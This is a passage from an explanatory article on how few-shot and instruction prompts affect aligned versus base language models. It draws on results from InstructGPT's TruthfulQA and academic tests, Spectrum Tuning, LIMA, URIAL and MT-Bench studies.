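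The new prompt keeps Alfred and Theo only as examples of the parents' taste. In the original, they also showed the format of the list, which the new prompt now states in words. It also says what the parents like about the names, because a model could otherwise pick up on the wrong feature, such as the alphabetical order. The last line is there because an aligned model asked for ten names might otherwise count Alfred and Theo among them.

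InstructGPT might well have handled the original prompt, because its training data included few-shot prompts and unfinished texts. The rewritten prompt mainly makes it clearer what the user wants.

### OpenAI's evaluation on both sets of prompts

Ouyang and colleagues repeated their evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, because prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Labelers still significantly preferred InstructGPT, and according to OpenAI, they also did so when GPT-3 had the few-shot prefix. The only difference Ouyang and colleagues mention is that the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on the GPT-3 prompts.

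This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the drop was slight and the simplest explanation for it doesn't fit very well. If fine-tuning had made the models worse at continuing unfinished documents, PPO-ptx should have dropped less than plain PPO, because PPO-ptx training mixed in ordinary pretraining text. But Ouyang and colleagues single out PPO-ptx for the drop.

The measure could also have hidden part of the effect, because it compared models with the SFT model, which is itself fine-tuned. If GPT-3-style prompts made all the fine-tuned models worse by the same amount, their scores against one another would not change. But GPT-3's score against the SFT model would rise, and Ouyang and colleagues report no significant rise.

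The two sets also contain different requests. Customers may have asked GPT-3 for harder or vaguer things, so a difference between the sets may not be due to the wording. A direct test would give the same model the same request in both styles, as with the two versions of the baby-name prompt.

### Three prompts for TruthfulQA

The TruthfulQA results come closer to a direct test, because OpenAI gave each model the same questions with three different prompts. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A base model may repeat the misconception because the web text it learned from contains it. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

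The test reports the percentage of answers that are true and the percentage that are both true and informative. "I have no comment" counts as true because it contains no falsehood, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

OpenAI used these prompts:

- The examples prompt shows six questions with answers and then the test question, so it is a few-shot prompt.
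- The advice prompt tells the model to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. It appears to contain no sample questions.
- The combined prompt puts the advice before the six sample questions.

Lin and colleagues had already used this advice with GPT-3. The table divides the answers of each 175-billion-parameter model into three groups. OpenAI published the share of answers that were true and the share that were both true and informative, and the last two columns are calculated from these by subtraction.

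| Model | Prompt | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Examples | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3 | Advice | 22.6% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3 | Combined | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| SFT model | Examples | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| SFT model | Advice | 25.7% | 40.8% | 33.5% |
| SFT model | Combined | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| PPO | Examples | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
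| PPO | Advice | 38.2% | 49.7% | 12.1% |
| PPO | Combined | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| PPO-ptx | Examples | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| PPO-ptx | Advice | 49.4% | 32.1% | 18.5% |
| PPO-ptx | Combined | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

GPT-3's share of true answers rose from 28% with the examples prompt to 57% with the advice prompt, because uninformative answers replaced many false ones. Its share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 25% to 23%, a difference that could easily be chance with 817 questions.

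The same advice hurt performance much more in the models trained with PPO. Plain PPO's share of true and informative answers fell from 75% to 38%. PPO-ptx's share fell from 69% to 49% with the advice prompt and to 32% with the combined prompt. The combined prompt better isolates the effect of the advice because it keeps the examples, whereas the advice prompt also removes them.

### Did the aligned models just do as they were told?

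The advice was to answer only with complete certainty, so a model that follows instructions well should decline to answer more often. Ouyang and colleagues present the result for the combined prompt as a success, writing that their PPO models erred towards true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, and that GPT-3 was not as good at this.

Whether the advice is worth following depends on how much the user minds a false answer. Suppose a true and informative answer is worth 1, an uninformative one is worth 0, and a false one costs $c$. If the advice loses $L$ useful answers and avoids $A$ false ones, it pays when

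$$c > \frac{L}{A}$$

For GPT-3 with the advice prompt, $L$ is 2.5 percentage points and $A$ is 28.6, so the advice is worthwhile even if a false answer is only 0.09 times as bad as a useful answer is good. For plain PPO, $L$ is 37.0 and $A$ is 12.4, so a false answer has to be about three times as bad as a useful answer is good. Someone who asks for complete certainty may well think false answers are that bad, for example on medical questions. To that extent the objection is right, and the fall in useful answers isn't a failure.

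A model that followed the advice well would give up mainly its wrong answers. With the advice prompt, plain PPO gave 51% as many useful answers and 49% as many false ones as with the examples prompt. Saying "I have no comment" to a random half of the questions would have had about the same result. The model did say less, as advised, but there is little sign that it chose which questions to answer by how certain it was. The combined prompt worked much better for this model, which gave 78% as many useful answers and only 23% as many false ones as with the examples prompt. The break-even cost was then about 0.9.

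With the combined prompt, PPO-ptx's useful answers fell by more than half, and its false answers rose from 29% to 39%. That is a worse result for any value of $c$, and obedience can't explain it. Since PPO-ptx is the version that OpenAI usually calls InstructGPT, this is the strongest evidence in the paper that a prompt suited to GPT-3 can harm an aligned model.

The cause is unclear, but PPO-ptx may have responded to the examples more as a base model would because its training included pretraining text. Adding the six examples to the advice lowered the share of true answers for GPT-3 (from 57% to 44%) and PPO-ptx (from 82% to 61%), but raised it for the SFT model and plain PPO. If most of the sample answers were confident, they would have conflicted with the advice, and a model that relies on patterns would have been more affected. This explanation is only a guess, because although the smallest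 models divide in the same way, the examples lowered the share of true answers for all four kinds of model at 6 billion parameters.

Results from the smaller models also show that the harm isn't general. The combined prompt raised plain PPO's share of true and informative answers from 52% to 79% at 1.3 billion parameters and from 57% to 70% at 6 billion. With the advice prompt, 93% of the 6-billion-parameter PPO model's answers were true, but only 19% were both true and informative, because it declined to answer or said nothing useful on about three questions in four.

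### Automatic scores

All these percentages come from models that OpenAI used as judges, which are versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings of answers. The judges predicted people's ratings of truthfulness about 90% of the time for earlier models, but they did worse on InstructGPT. In a February 2022 follow-up post, Evans, Lin and Hilton reported that preliminary human ratings were lower than the automatic scores for both truthfulness and informativeness.

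They suggested that InstructGPT's style was to blame. Its answers were long and usually mentioned some concrete claim, often without asserting it, which could make them look informative. The answers were also full of hedges, and hedged answers tended to be true in the data the judges had learned from. But InstructGPT often wrote that it is hard to say whether something is true because it depends on various factors, and Evans and colleagues count that hedge as a falsehood when the factors don't explain the difficulty.

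Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated PPO's gains. By those scores, PPO-ptx with the examples prompt gave true and informative answers 2.7 times as often as GPT-3. They describe the improvement in human ratings as small but significant, although they write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

The scoring errors matter for the mismatch because they probably weren't equal across prompts. A long, hedged answer is harder to judge than "I have no comment." If the judges were too generous mainly with the examples prompt, the aligned models started from a lower level than the table shows and lost less. For instance, if PPO-ptx's rate with the examples prompt were twice GPT-3's, it would be about 50%. Its fall to 49% with the advice prompt would then disappear, leaving only the fall to 32% with the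 combined prompt. The sizes of these effects are therefore quite uncertain, and the result for the combined prompt is the most likely to hold up under better scoring.

The comparison between GPT-3 and the aligned models has another weakness. Lin and colleagues used GPT-3 to help filter the questions, which made the test harder for GPT-3 in particular. On the questions they had not selected this way, PPO's advantage was a couple of percentage points smaller.

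### Examples and the alignment tax

If GPT-3-style prompts were bad for aligned models in general, solved examples should lower their scores on academic tests too. OpenAI ran eight such tests both with and without examples. Here are five of them for the largest models, with the score without examples first:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (find an answer in a passage) | 64.3 → 69.8 | 43.7 → 52.0 | 59.9 → 69.9 |
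| DROP (count or compare facts in a passage) | 27.5 → 35.3 | 13.1 → 27.8 | 15.2 → 33.3 |
| QuAC (answer a series of questions on a passage) | 42.6 → 45.4 | 34.5 → 36.0 | 41.6 → 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 → 39.9 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 34.3 → 36.8 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 56.3 → 61.4 | 70.4 → 71.1 | 66.8 → 76.5 |

Few-shot examples raised PPO-ptx's score on all eight tests. On six of them, including SQuADv2 and DROP, they helped PPO-ptx more than they helped GPT-3. Plain PPO gained on seven and lost about 3 points on the eighth, a pronoun test with only 104 questions.

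Plain PPO still did much worse than GPT-3 on several tests. With examples in the prompt, it trailed GPT-3 by about 18 points on SQuADv2 and 7 on DROP, a heavy alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worry that such losses give people a reason to use a more capable model that is not aligned. PPO-ptx avoided most of the loss. With examples, it matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and trailed it by 2 points on DROP. The paper still lists SQuADv2 among the tests where PPO-ptx lags, which fits the scores without examples better than the scores with them.

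The alignment tax may also depend on how long training lasts. When OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as long as usual, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

On DROP, examples cut PPO-ptx's deficit from 12 points to 2, so most of the deficit without examples can't have been a permanent loss of ability. Answer format is a likely explanation. DROP, like QuAC and SQuADv2, scores word overlap with a reference answer, and the examples show an aligned model that a few words are enough, such as "25 to 44" for an age group. Format can explain only part of plain PPO's deficit, since that model remained far behind on SQuADv2 with the same examples.

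The SQuADv2 prompt, like the combined prompt for TruthfulQA, begins with advice on when not to answer, followed by examples. It tells the model to reply "Not in background" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. PPO-ptx gained 10 points from the examples on SQuADv2, but it lost 18 points of useful answers on TruthfulQA when OpenAI added examples to the advice. The conditions for declining to answer may explain some of the difference. A model can compare an answer with a passage in its prompt, but the TruthfulQA condition, "completely certain", gives it nothing to check and sets a standard that few answers could meet. When customers moved a GPT-3 prompt to InstructGPT, strongly worded warnings of this kind were therefore a better candidate for rewriting than the solved examples.

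## When do examples in the prompt help or hurt an aligned model?

InstructGPT gave fewer useful answers on TruthfulQA with a prompt suited to GPT-3, but it did better on academic tests when the prompt included solved examples. Results for models released since 2023 are also mixed, and the effect depends largely on what the examples are for. They can show the form of the answer, such as a single letter instead of a sentence. They can teach a mapping the model could not have guessed, such as which of a bank's 77 categories a complaint belongs to. They can also steer the model towards a particular style or range of answers, as when a user pastes in old emails to get a new one in the same voice.

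Newer aligned models still benefit from examples that show the form of an answer or explain unfamiliar categories, but examples don't help the stronger models solve mathematics problems. Aligned models most often do worse than their base models at being steered by examples, so some of the old mismatch remains. Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and none of it covers the leading commercial models of 2026.

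### Worked examples in mathematics

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples, which show the solution steps as well as the answer, still help recent models with mathematics. They used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of 5,000 high school competition problems. The models were aligned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and others. Every prompt, with or without examples, included instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`.

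The apparent benefit of eight worked examples on GSM8K came from a scoring error. Popular evaluation software takes the last number in the output as the model's answer. If a model correctly writes "She earns `\boxed{18}` dollars by selling 9 eggs," the software takes 9 as the answer and marks it wrong. A model that has just seen eight solutions ending in "So the answer is" and a number tends to finish the same way, so the software finds the right number.

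When Cheng and colleagues changed the software to read the number in the box, the prompt without examples scored higher than all the others. The comparison was unfair because they had corrected only that prompt's scores. After they corrected all the scores, examples still brought the strong models no real gain. They tried several methods of choosing examples and several numbers of examples, and most did no better than the instruction alone. The few that did better on GSM8K gained about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three problems. On MATH, nearly all did worse.

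Another test supports the view that the examples were mainly fixing the format. Under the original scoring, accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the questions in the examples with "xxx", and fell further when they replaced the solutions too. When they also removed the closing phrase "So the answer is", accuracy dropped to the level of a prompt with no examples.

Examples with worked solutions by stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally did better than the standard eight examples but seldom beat the instruction alone. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference, especially for the 72-billion-parameter model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

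"Ignore" is too strong a word for how at least one of their models treated the examples. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, so its accuracy was about 86% either way. But it got only 91 of the same problems wrong both times. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The examples evidently changed its reasoning on many problems, correcting about as many answers as they made wrong.

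Worked examples improved the reasoning of some weaker and older models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. These models were also aligned, so alignment alone doesn't make worked examples redundant. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that a few more solutions add nothing. Their main experiments excluded base models because the outputs were unstable, so the study can't separate the effect of alignment from that of better pretraining.

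### Answers in an unexpected form

Many benchmarks date from the era of base models and present each question as plain text to continue. An aligned model has usually learned to answer in a chat format, where special markers separate the user's turn from its own. If a benchmark leaves out these markers, or accepts only a single letter when the model tends to write a sentence, the score can greatly understate what the model knows.

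In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an aligned model, with different numbers of examples in the prompt. Their scores probably include a case where examples helped or hurt the model. The baseline is apparently a prompt with no examples.

| Test | Baseline | 4 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
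| FDA (extract information from documents) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| DROP (count or compare facts in a passage) | 10.8 | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| English-to-German translation | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.5 |

The model must have known most of the ARC answers already, because four solved questions cannot have taught it enough science to raise its score from 39% to 94%. Upasani and colleagues scored this test by exact match, so a correct choice in the wrong form was marked wrong. If the model already knew 93.7% of the answers and lost marks only for their form, it gave them in the expected form about 41% of the time without examples (38.8/93.7). The researchers did not check whether form caused the low score, but it would explain why 32 examples did no better than four.

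The DROP scores look too low even with examples. GPT-3 scored more than twice as high in OpenAI's tests, and a much stronger model is unlikely to be worse at reading. The word-overlap scoring is a likely culprit. Suppose the reference answer is two words long and the model gives both words in a sentence of twenty. Its precision $P$ is 2/20 and its recall $R$ is 1, so the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{1.1} \approx 0.18$$

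or 18 out of 100 for a correct answer. Differences between the two test set-ups could also have played a part.

### DeepSeek R1 and few-shot prompts

DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises users to avoid few-shot prompts with R1, on the grounds that they degrade its performance on complex tasks. It recommends an instruction prompt or a structured one instead, but this advice is a usage guideline rather than an experimental result.

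The way DeepSeek trained R1 may explain why examples in the prompt would hurt it. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that a model that copies human solutions can't find better ways of reasoning than people use. R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, therefore learned from verifiable rewards without any human solutions, and its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each training prompt contained a short instruction and a single question, so R1-Zero got no practice in using solved examples. Short human solutions in a prompt might lead such a model to cut its own reasoning short. This is only a guess about R1, because its training was more varied.

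Examples helped R1 a great deal on a simpler task, sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to a peak of 91.29% with 30, which removed more than 60% of its errors. Examples can show where the dataset draws the line between neutral and mildly positive, which a model can't tell from a lukewarm review alone, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. A general rule against few-shot prompts for R1 would therefore be too broad.

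### Labelled examples for unfamiliar categories

Aligned models can also make better use of labelled examples than their base versions. Upasani and colleagues compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77, which asks models to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. With 3,850 labelled examples in the prompt, the aligned model scored 80.8% and the base model 33.9%. With 5,390 examples, the most that fit in the 128,000-token context window, they scored 82.3% and 35.9%. Both models had the same prompt, so part of the gap may be due to a layout that did not suit the base model. But a gap of more than 45 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment makes models generally bad at using examples.

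*Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) found a difference in the same direction with far fewer examples. The task was to detect advertisements for illegal goods and services in search results and on Twitter. With 32 examples chosen for their similarity to the text being classified, the aligned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all outperformed the base versions.

They also swapped the labels in the prompt, so that "illicit" marked harmless texts and "benign" marked illegal promotions, which helps show whether examples can teach an aligned model something new. An aligned Mistral model did poorly with fewer than 16 examples, but with 32 or more it did about as well as with the normal labels, and sometimes slightly better. The model had learned a rule that contradicted the usual meaning of the words, so it wasn't just recognising a familiar task. Min and colleagues' experiment with random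 labels could not have shown this, because random labels contain no rule to learn.

When the task had 13 categories, even many examples never made arbitrary symbols work as well as meaningful names. Gemma 2B, a small aligned model, failed to give any of the permitted labels up to 59% of the time, so Wu and colleagues dropped it from later tests.

Examples can also hurt performance in this kind of task. When Wu and colleagues removed the labels but kept the 32 texts, Mistral did worse than with no examples and wrongly flagged 42% of harmless texts, up from 8% with labels. On Banking77, the aligned Llama model scored 83.4% when Upasani and colleagues gave it the most similar example from each of the 77 categories, but only 67.4% when they gave it the 70 most similar from each. They think the additional examples were increasingly redundant.

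### Higher scores and larger gains

An aligned model may score higher than a base model when both are given examples, but gain less from them. Suppose four examples raise a base model's accuracy from 45% to 57% and an aligned model's from 70% to 71%. The aligned model is the better choice, although the examples added 12 points to the base model's accuracy and only 1 point to the aligned model's.

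In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that take both images and text. They tested 26 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on nine kinds of task, such as counting objects and judging where they are. The aligned models did well with no examples, but four or eight examples helped them only slightly or made them a little worse. Base models gained much more, in some cases over 10 points.

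A model that starts with a high score also has less room to improve, so a small gain doesn't prove that it uses examples badly. Small losses may be due to chance, because the benchmark has 250 questions for each kind of task, which gives a score of 70% on one task a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

Examples with written-out reasoning lowered the scores of all the models, base and aligned. Dogan and colleagues suspect that the reasoning distracts the models from the image. The reasoning may also have been poor, because a 7-billion-parameter model wrote it. When that model got an answer wrong, the researchers gave it the correct answer and had it write a new explanation, which could easily be an after-the-fact justification.

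On Banking77, by contrast, the aligned model gained more overall and scored higher. With one to five examples per category, the base model was still close to chance (about 1.3% for 77 categories). The last 1,540 examples helped both models about equally, adding 2.0 points for the base model and 1.5 for the aligned one. The images in FewMMBench mostly required skills the aligned models already had, while Banking77 required them to learn how one bank sorts messages.

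### Steering towards a person or a range of answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the mismatch persists. The paper distinguishes between using examples to bring out an ability the model already has and in-context steerability. A steerable model can use new information in the prompt to override its usual expectations and match an unfamiliar source of answers, such as one person's opinions or writing style. These tasks have no generally correct answer, so the model should start with many possibilities and narrow them down as it sees more examples.

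One study compared the base and aligned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on more than 90 tasks. To be fair to the aligned models, the researchers tried the base model's plain prompt and two chat-style prompts, and reported whichever worked best. Missing chat formatting is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The aligned model was significantly less accurate than its base version in 35 comparisons, about equal in 33 and more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what aligned models train on. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, the aligned versions were better in 8 comparisons, equal in 13 and worse in only 2. (The paper gives totals of 76 and 24, one more in each case than these counts add up to.)

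Sorensen and colleagues also measured the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a person's next answer after seeing a description of the task and the earlier answers. One task uses the World Values Survey, with the model predicting a person's next answer from up to 21 earlier ones:

| Model | Accuracy, base → aligned | Loss, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 |
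| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 |

For Gemma and Qwen, accuracy barely changes between the base and aligned models, but the loss more than doubles. A loss of 1.50 means that the model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22% ($e^{-1.50}$), while a loss of 4.10 means less than 2%. The aligned Gemma model is far too confident when it is wrong. A user who wants a single guess would hardly notice, but a researcher simulating how opinions vary among a thousand people would get much worse results.

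The damage also depends on how developers align the model. On multiple-choice tasks, the aligned Gemma and Qwen models had a higher loss than their base versions in all 50 comparisons. The aligned Llama model's loss was higher in 11 comparisons, about the same in 11 and lower in 3.

The comparison is between two models given the same examples, and the aligned one mostly used them less well. This does not show that examples made the aligned models worse than they would have been without any. Sorensen and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including prior tendencies too strong for examples to override and too much training on tasks with one right answer, but they did not test these explanations.

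### Spectrum Tuning

To remedy this, Sorensen and colleagues apply a different kind of supervised fine-tuning to the base model. Each training text describes a task and then gives answers from a single source, such as one person's replies to a survey, in random order. They train the model only to predict the answers, and it goes through the data once.

The model has only the description when it predicts the first answer in the series, so its best strategy is to spread its probability over all the plausible answers. It can predict later answers better by adjusting to the ones it has already seen. The researchers leave the description out of a fifth of the training texts, so the model has to work from the answers alone.

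On new tasks, this tuning mostly preserved the base model's steerability and sometimes improved it. In multiple-choice tasks, the tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other, though their accuracy was usually about the same. In free-text tasks, they tied in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1.

The advantage is clearer when a user wants many different answers. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check, and generated 100 answers to each. The table shows how many of the 100 were both valid and different from one another, averaged over the three model families:

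| Model | Description only | Three examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Aligned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, compared with more than 70% of the aligned models' answers. However, the aligned models kept repeating answers. Examples helped both, but the base models improved far more. Someone who needs fifty story ideas may therefore do better with a base model and three examples than with an aligned model, though many companies don't make their base models available.

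Spectrum-tuned models are not a full replacement for ordinary aligned models. On general tests of ability, they did about as well as base models and mostly worse than aligned ones. They also often failed to follow exact requirements, such as a request for a five-word answer.

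## Can prompting match fine-tuning on stronger base models?

With a good prompt, a newer base model can answer a single request about as well as the same model after light fine-tuning. The prompted model usually does worse than the aligned models that companies release, especially when the user asks a follow-up question. Newer base models may also have been pretrained on many instructions and answers, so a prompt that works on them might not have worked on GPT-3.

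### The claim that alignment is mostly style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

LIMA is Meta's LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on only 1,000 prompts and answers, without any human rankings. Three-quarters of these examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the others. The prompts were varied, but the answers all sounded like a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

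DaVinci003 has a different base model from LIMA, so fine-tuning may not explain why it lost the comparison. Alpaca 65B is a better comparison because it was fine-tuned from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, but on 52,000 examples instead of a thousand. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca too. A thousand good examples can therefore work better than a much larger set, though they may be too few to teach some behaviors. LIMA's training set had only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

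### Comparing base and aligned models token by token

LIMA still needed fine-tuning. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at what fine-tuning changes. They had an aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's token.

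Across 1,000 prompts, the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B had the same most likely token at 77.7% of positions. The aligned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were also mostly the base model's most likely token. The tokens that differed most were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they were more common early in the answer.

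These percentages make the models look more alike than they would be in use, because the base model always continues an answer that the aligned model has begun. Suppose each token has a 77.7% chance of matching, independently of the others. The chance that a base model left to itself would match the first ten tokens is then

$$0.777^{10} \approx 0.08$$

and in practice it would be lower, since early tokens differ more. One early token can also decide whether GPT-3 writes a story about a frog or another writing exercise. The comparison is better evidence that a base model can continue a good answer than that it will start one. That leaves a clear job for a prompt.

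### URIAL's three examples

Lin and colleagues' prompt, URIAL, is a 1,011-token few-shot prefix. It consists of a system message describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three fixed example questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, give details in a numbered list where suitable, and end with a short summary. In the answer about the friend, the assistant comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests a better alternative.

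GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful ones:

| Model | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, aligned | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
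| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, aligned | 4.36 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 3.70 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 3.19 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B, aligned | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.90 | 4.49 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.80 |

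URIAL beat fine-tuning on every quality for Mistral 7B and on all but safety for Llama 2 70B. On the weaker Llama 2 7B, it beat fine-tuning only on helpfulness. The style of the examples made a large difference. With plainly written examples and no system message, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18.

The scores call for caution because Lin and colleagues modelled the lists on ChatGPT's habits, and a GPT judge may favour answers that resemble its own. People comparing pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based judgements 87.8% of the time, so such a bias probably doesn't fully explain the scores. Lin and colleagues also found open models weak at coding and mathematics, with or without URIAL, and say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents.

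### Choosing examples to suit each question

Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, chose new examples for each request by searching 9,716 prompts for the ones most similar to the user's. He put about nine of them in the model's context with their answers, placing the most similar last. On LIMA's test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, this raised the base Llama 2 13B's win rate against text-davinci-003 (called DaVinci003 in the LIMA paper) from 11.4% to 78.4%. The aligned Llama 2 13B won 84.1% of the time.

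Randomly chosen examples gave a win rate of 62.9%, so about three-quarters of the gain did not depend on the examples' relevance. This fits the idea that examples mostly show a base model what kind of reply to give. Lin and colleagues also tried retrieving similar examples. On Llama 2 7B, these did better than plain fixed examples but worse than URIAL.

Han's base model benefited indirectly from fine-tuning, because ChatGPT, a fine-tuned model, had written all the example answers. When asked to insult the user with swear words, the base model refused in some runs and complied in others, perhaps because the retrieved examples included both refusals and normal answers.

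### Follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench. In this test the model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. The table shows five of their nine pairs, with the base model's score first:

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
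|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The aligned version scored higher on average in all nine pairs, and higher on the first turn in seven. Lin and colleagues had already tested the two exceptions, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, so the results they reported were partly due to their choice of models. Fine-tuning still helped when the base model was stronger. With URIAL, Llama 3 70B scored only 0.1 higher than Llama 2 70B on the first turn, while its aligned version scored 1.6 higher than Llama 2's. However, GPT-4 graded its own answers, which may have widened the gap in the GPT-4 pair.

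The second-turn scores are probably low because URIAL's examples all end after one reply, so the prompt never shows how to handle a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original three examples and adding three two-turn ones under a separate label raised it to 6.71, which closed more than half of the gap to the aligned model. Mistral 7B improved less, from 5.55 to 6.31 at best. They did not try this on GPT-4-Base, so the effect of better examples on its second-turn drop is unknown. LIMA had a similar weakness, and adding 30 conversations to its training data greatly improved its handling of follow-ups.

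Part of URIAL's success comes from the decoding settings. At temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, the base Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 6.99 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at some other settings, while the aligned version did about equally well at all of them.

The answers in the examples also have to fit their questions. When Zhao and colleagues paired each question with the next question's answer, Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04, below its score with no examples. Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm therefore doesn't extend to open-ended requests.

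### More examples, and the same examples in training

Llama 3.1 8B's context window fits more than 200 examples. Zhao and colleagues filled the prompt with examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 good instructions and answers, but first-turn scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples. Second-turn scores fell as they added more single-turn examples.

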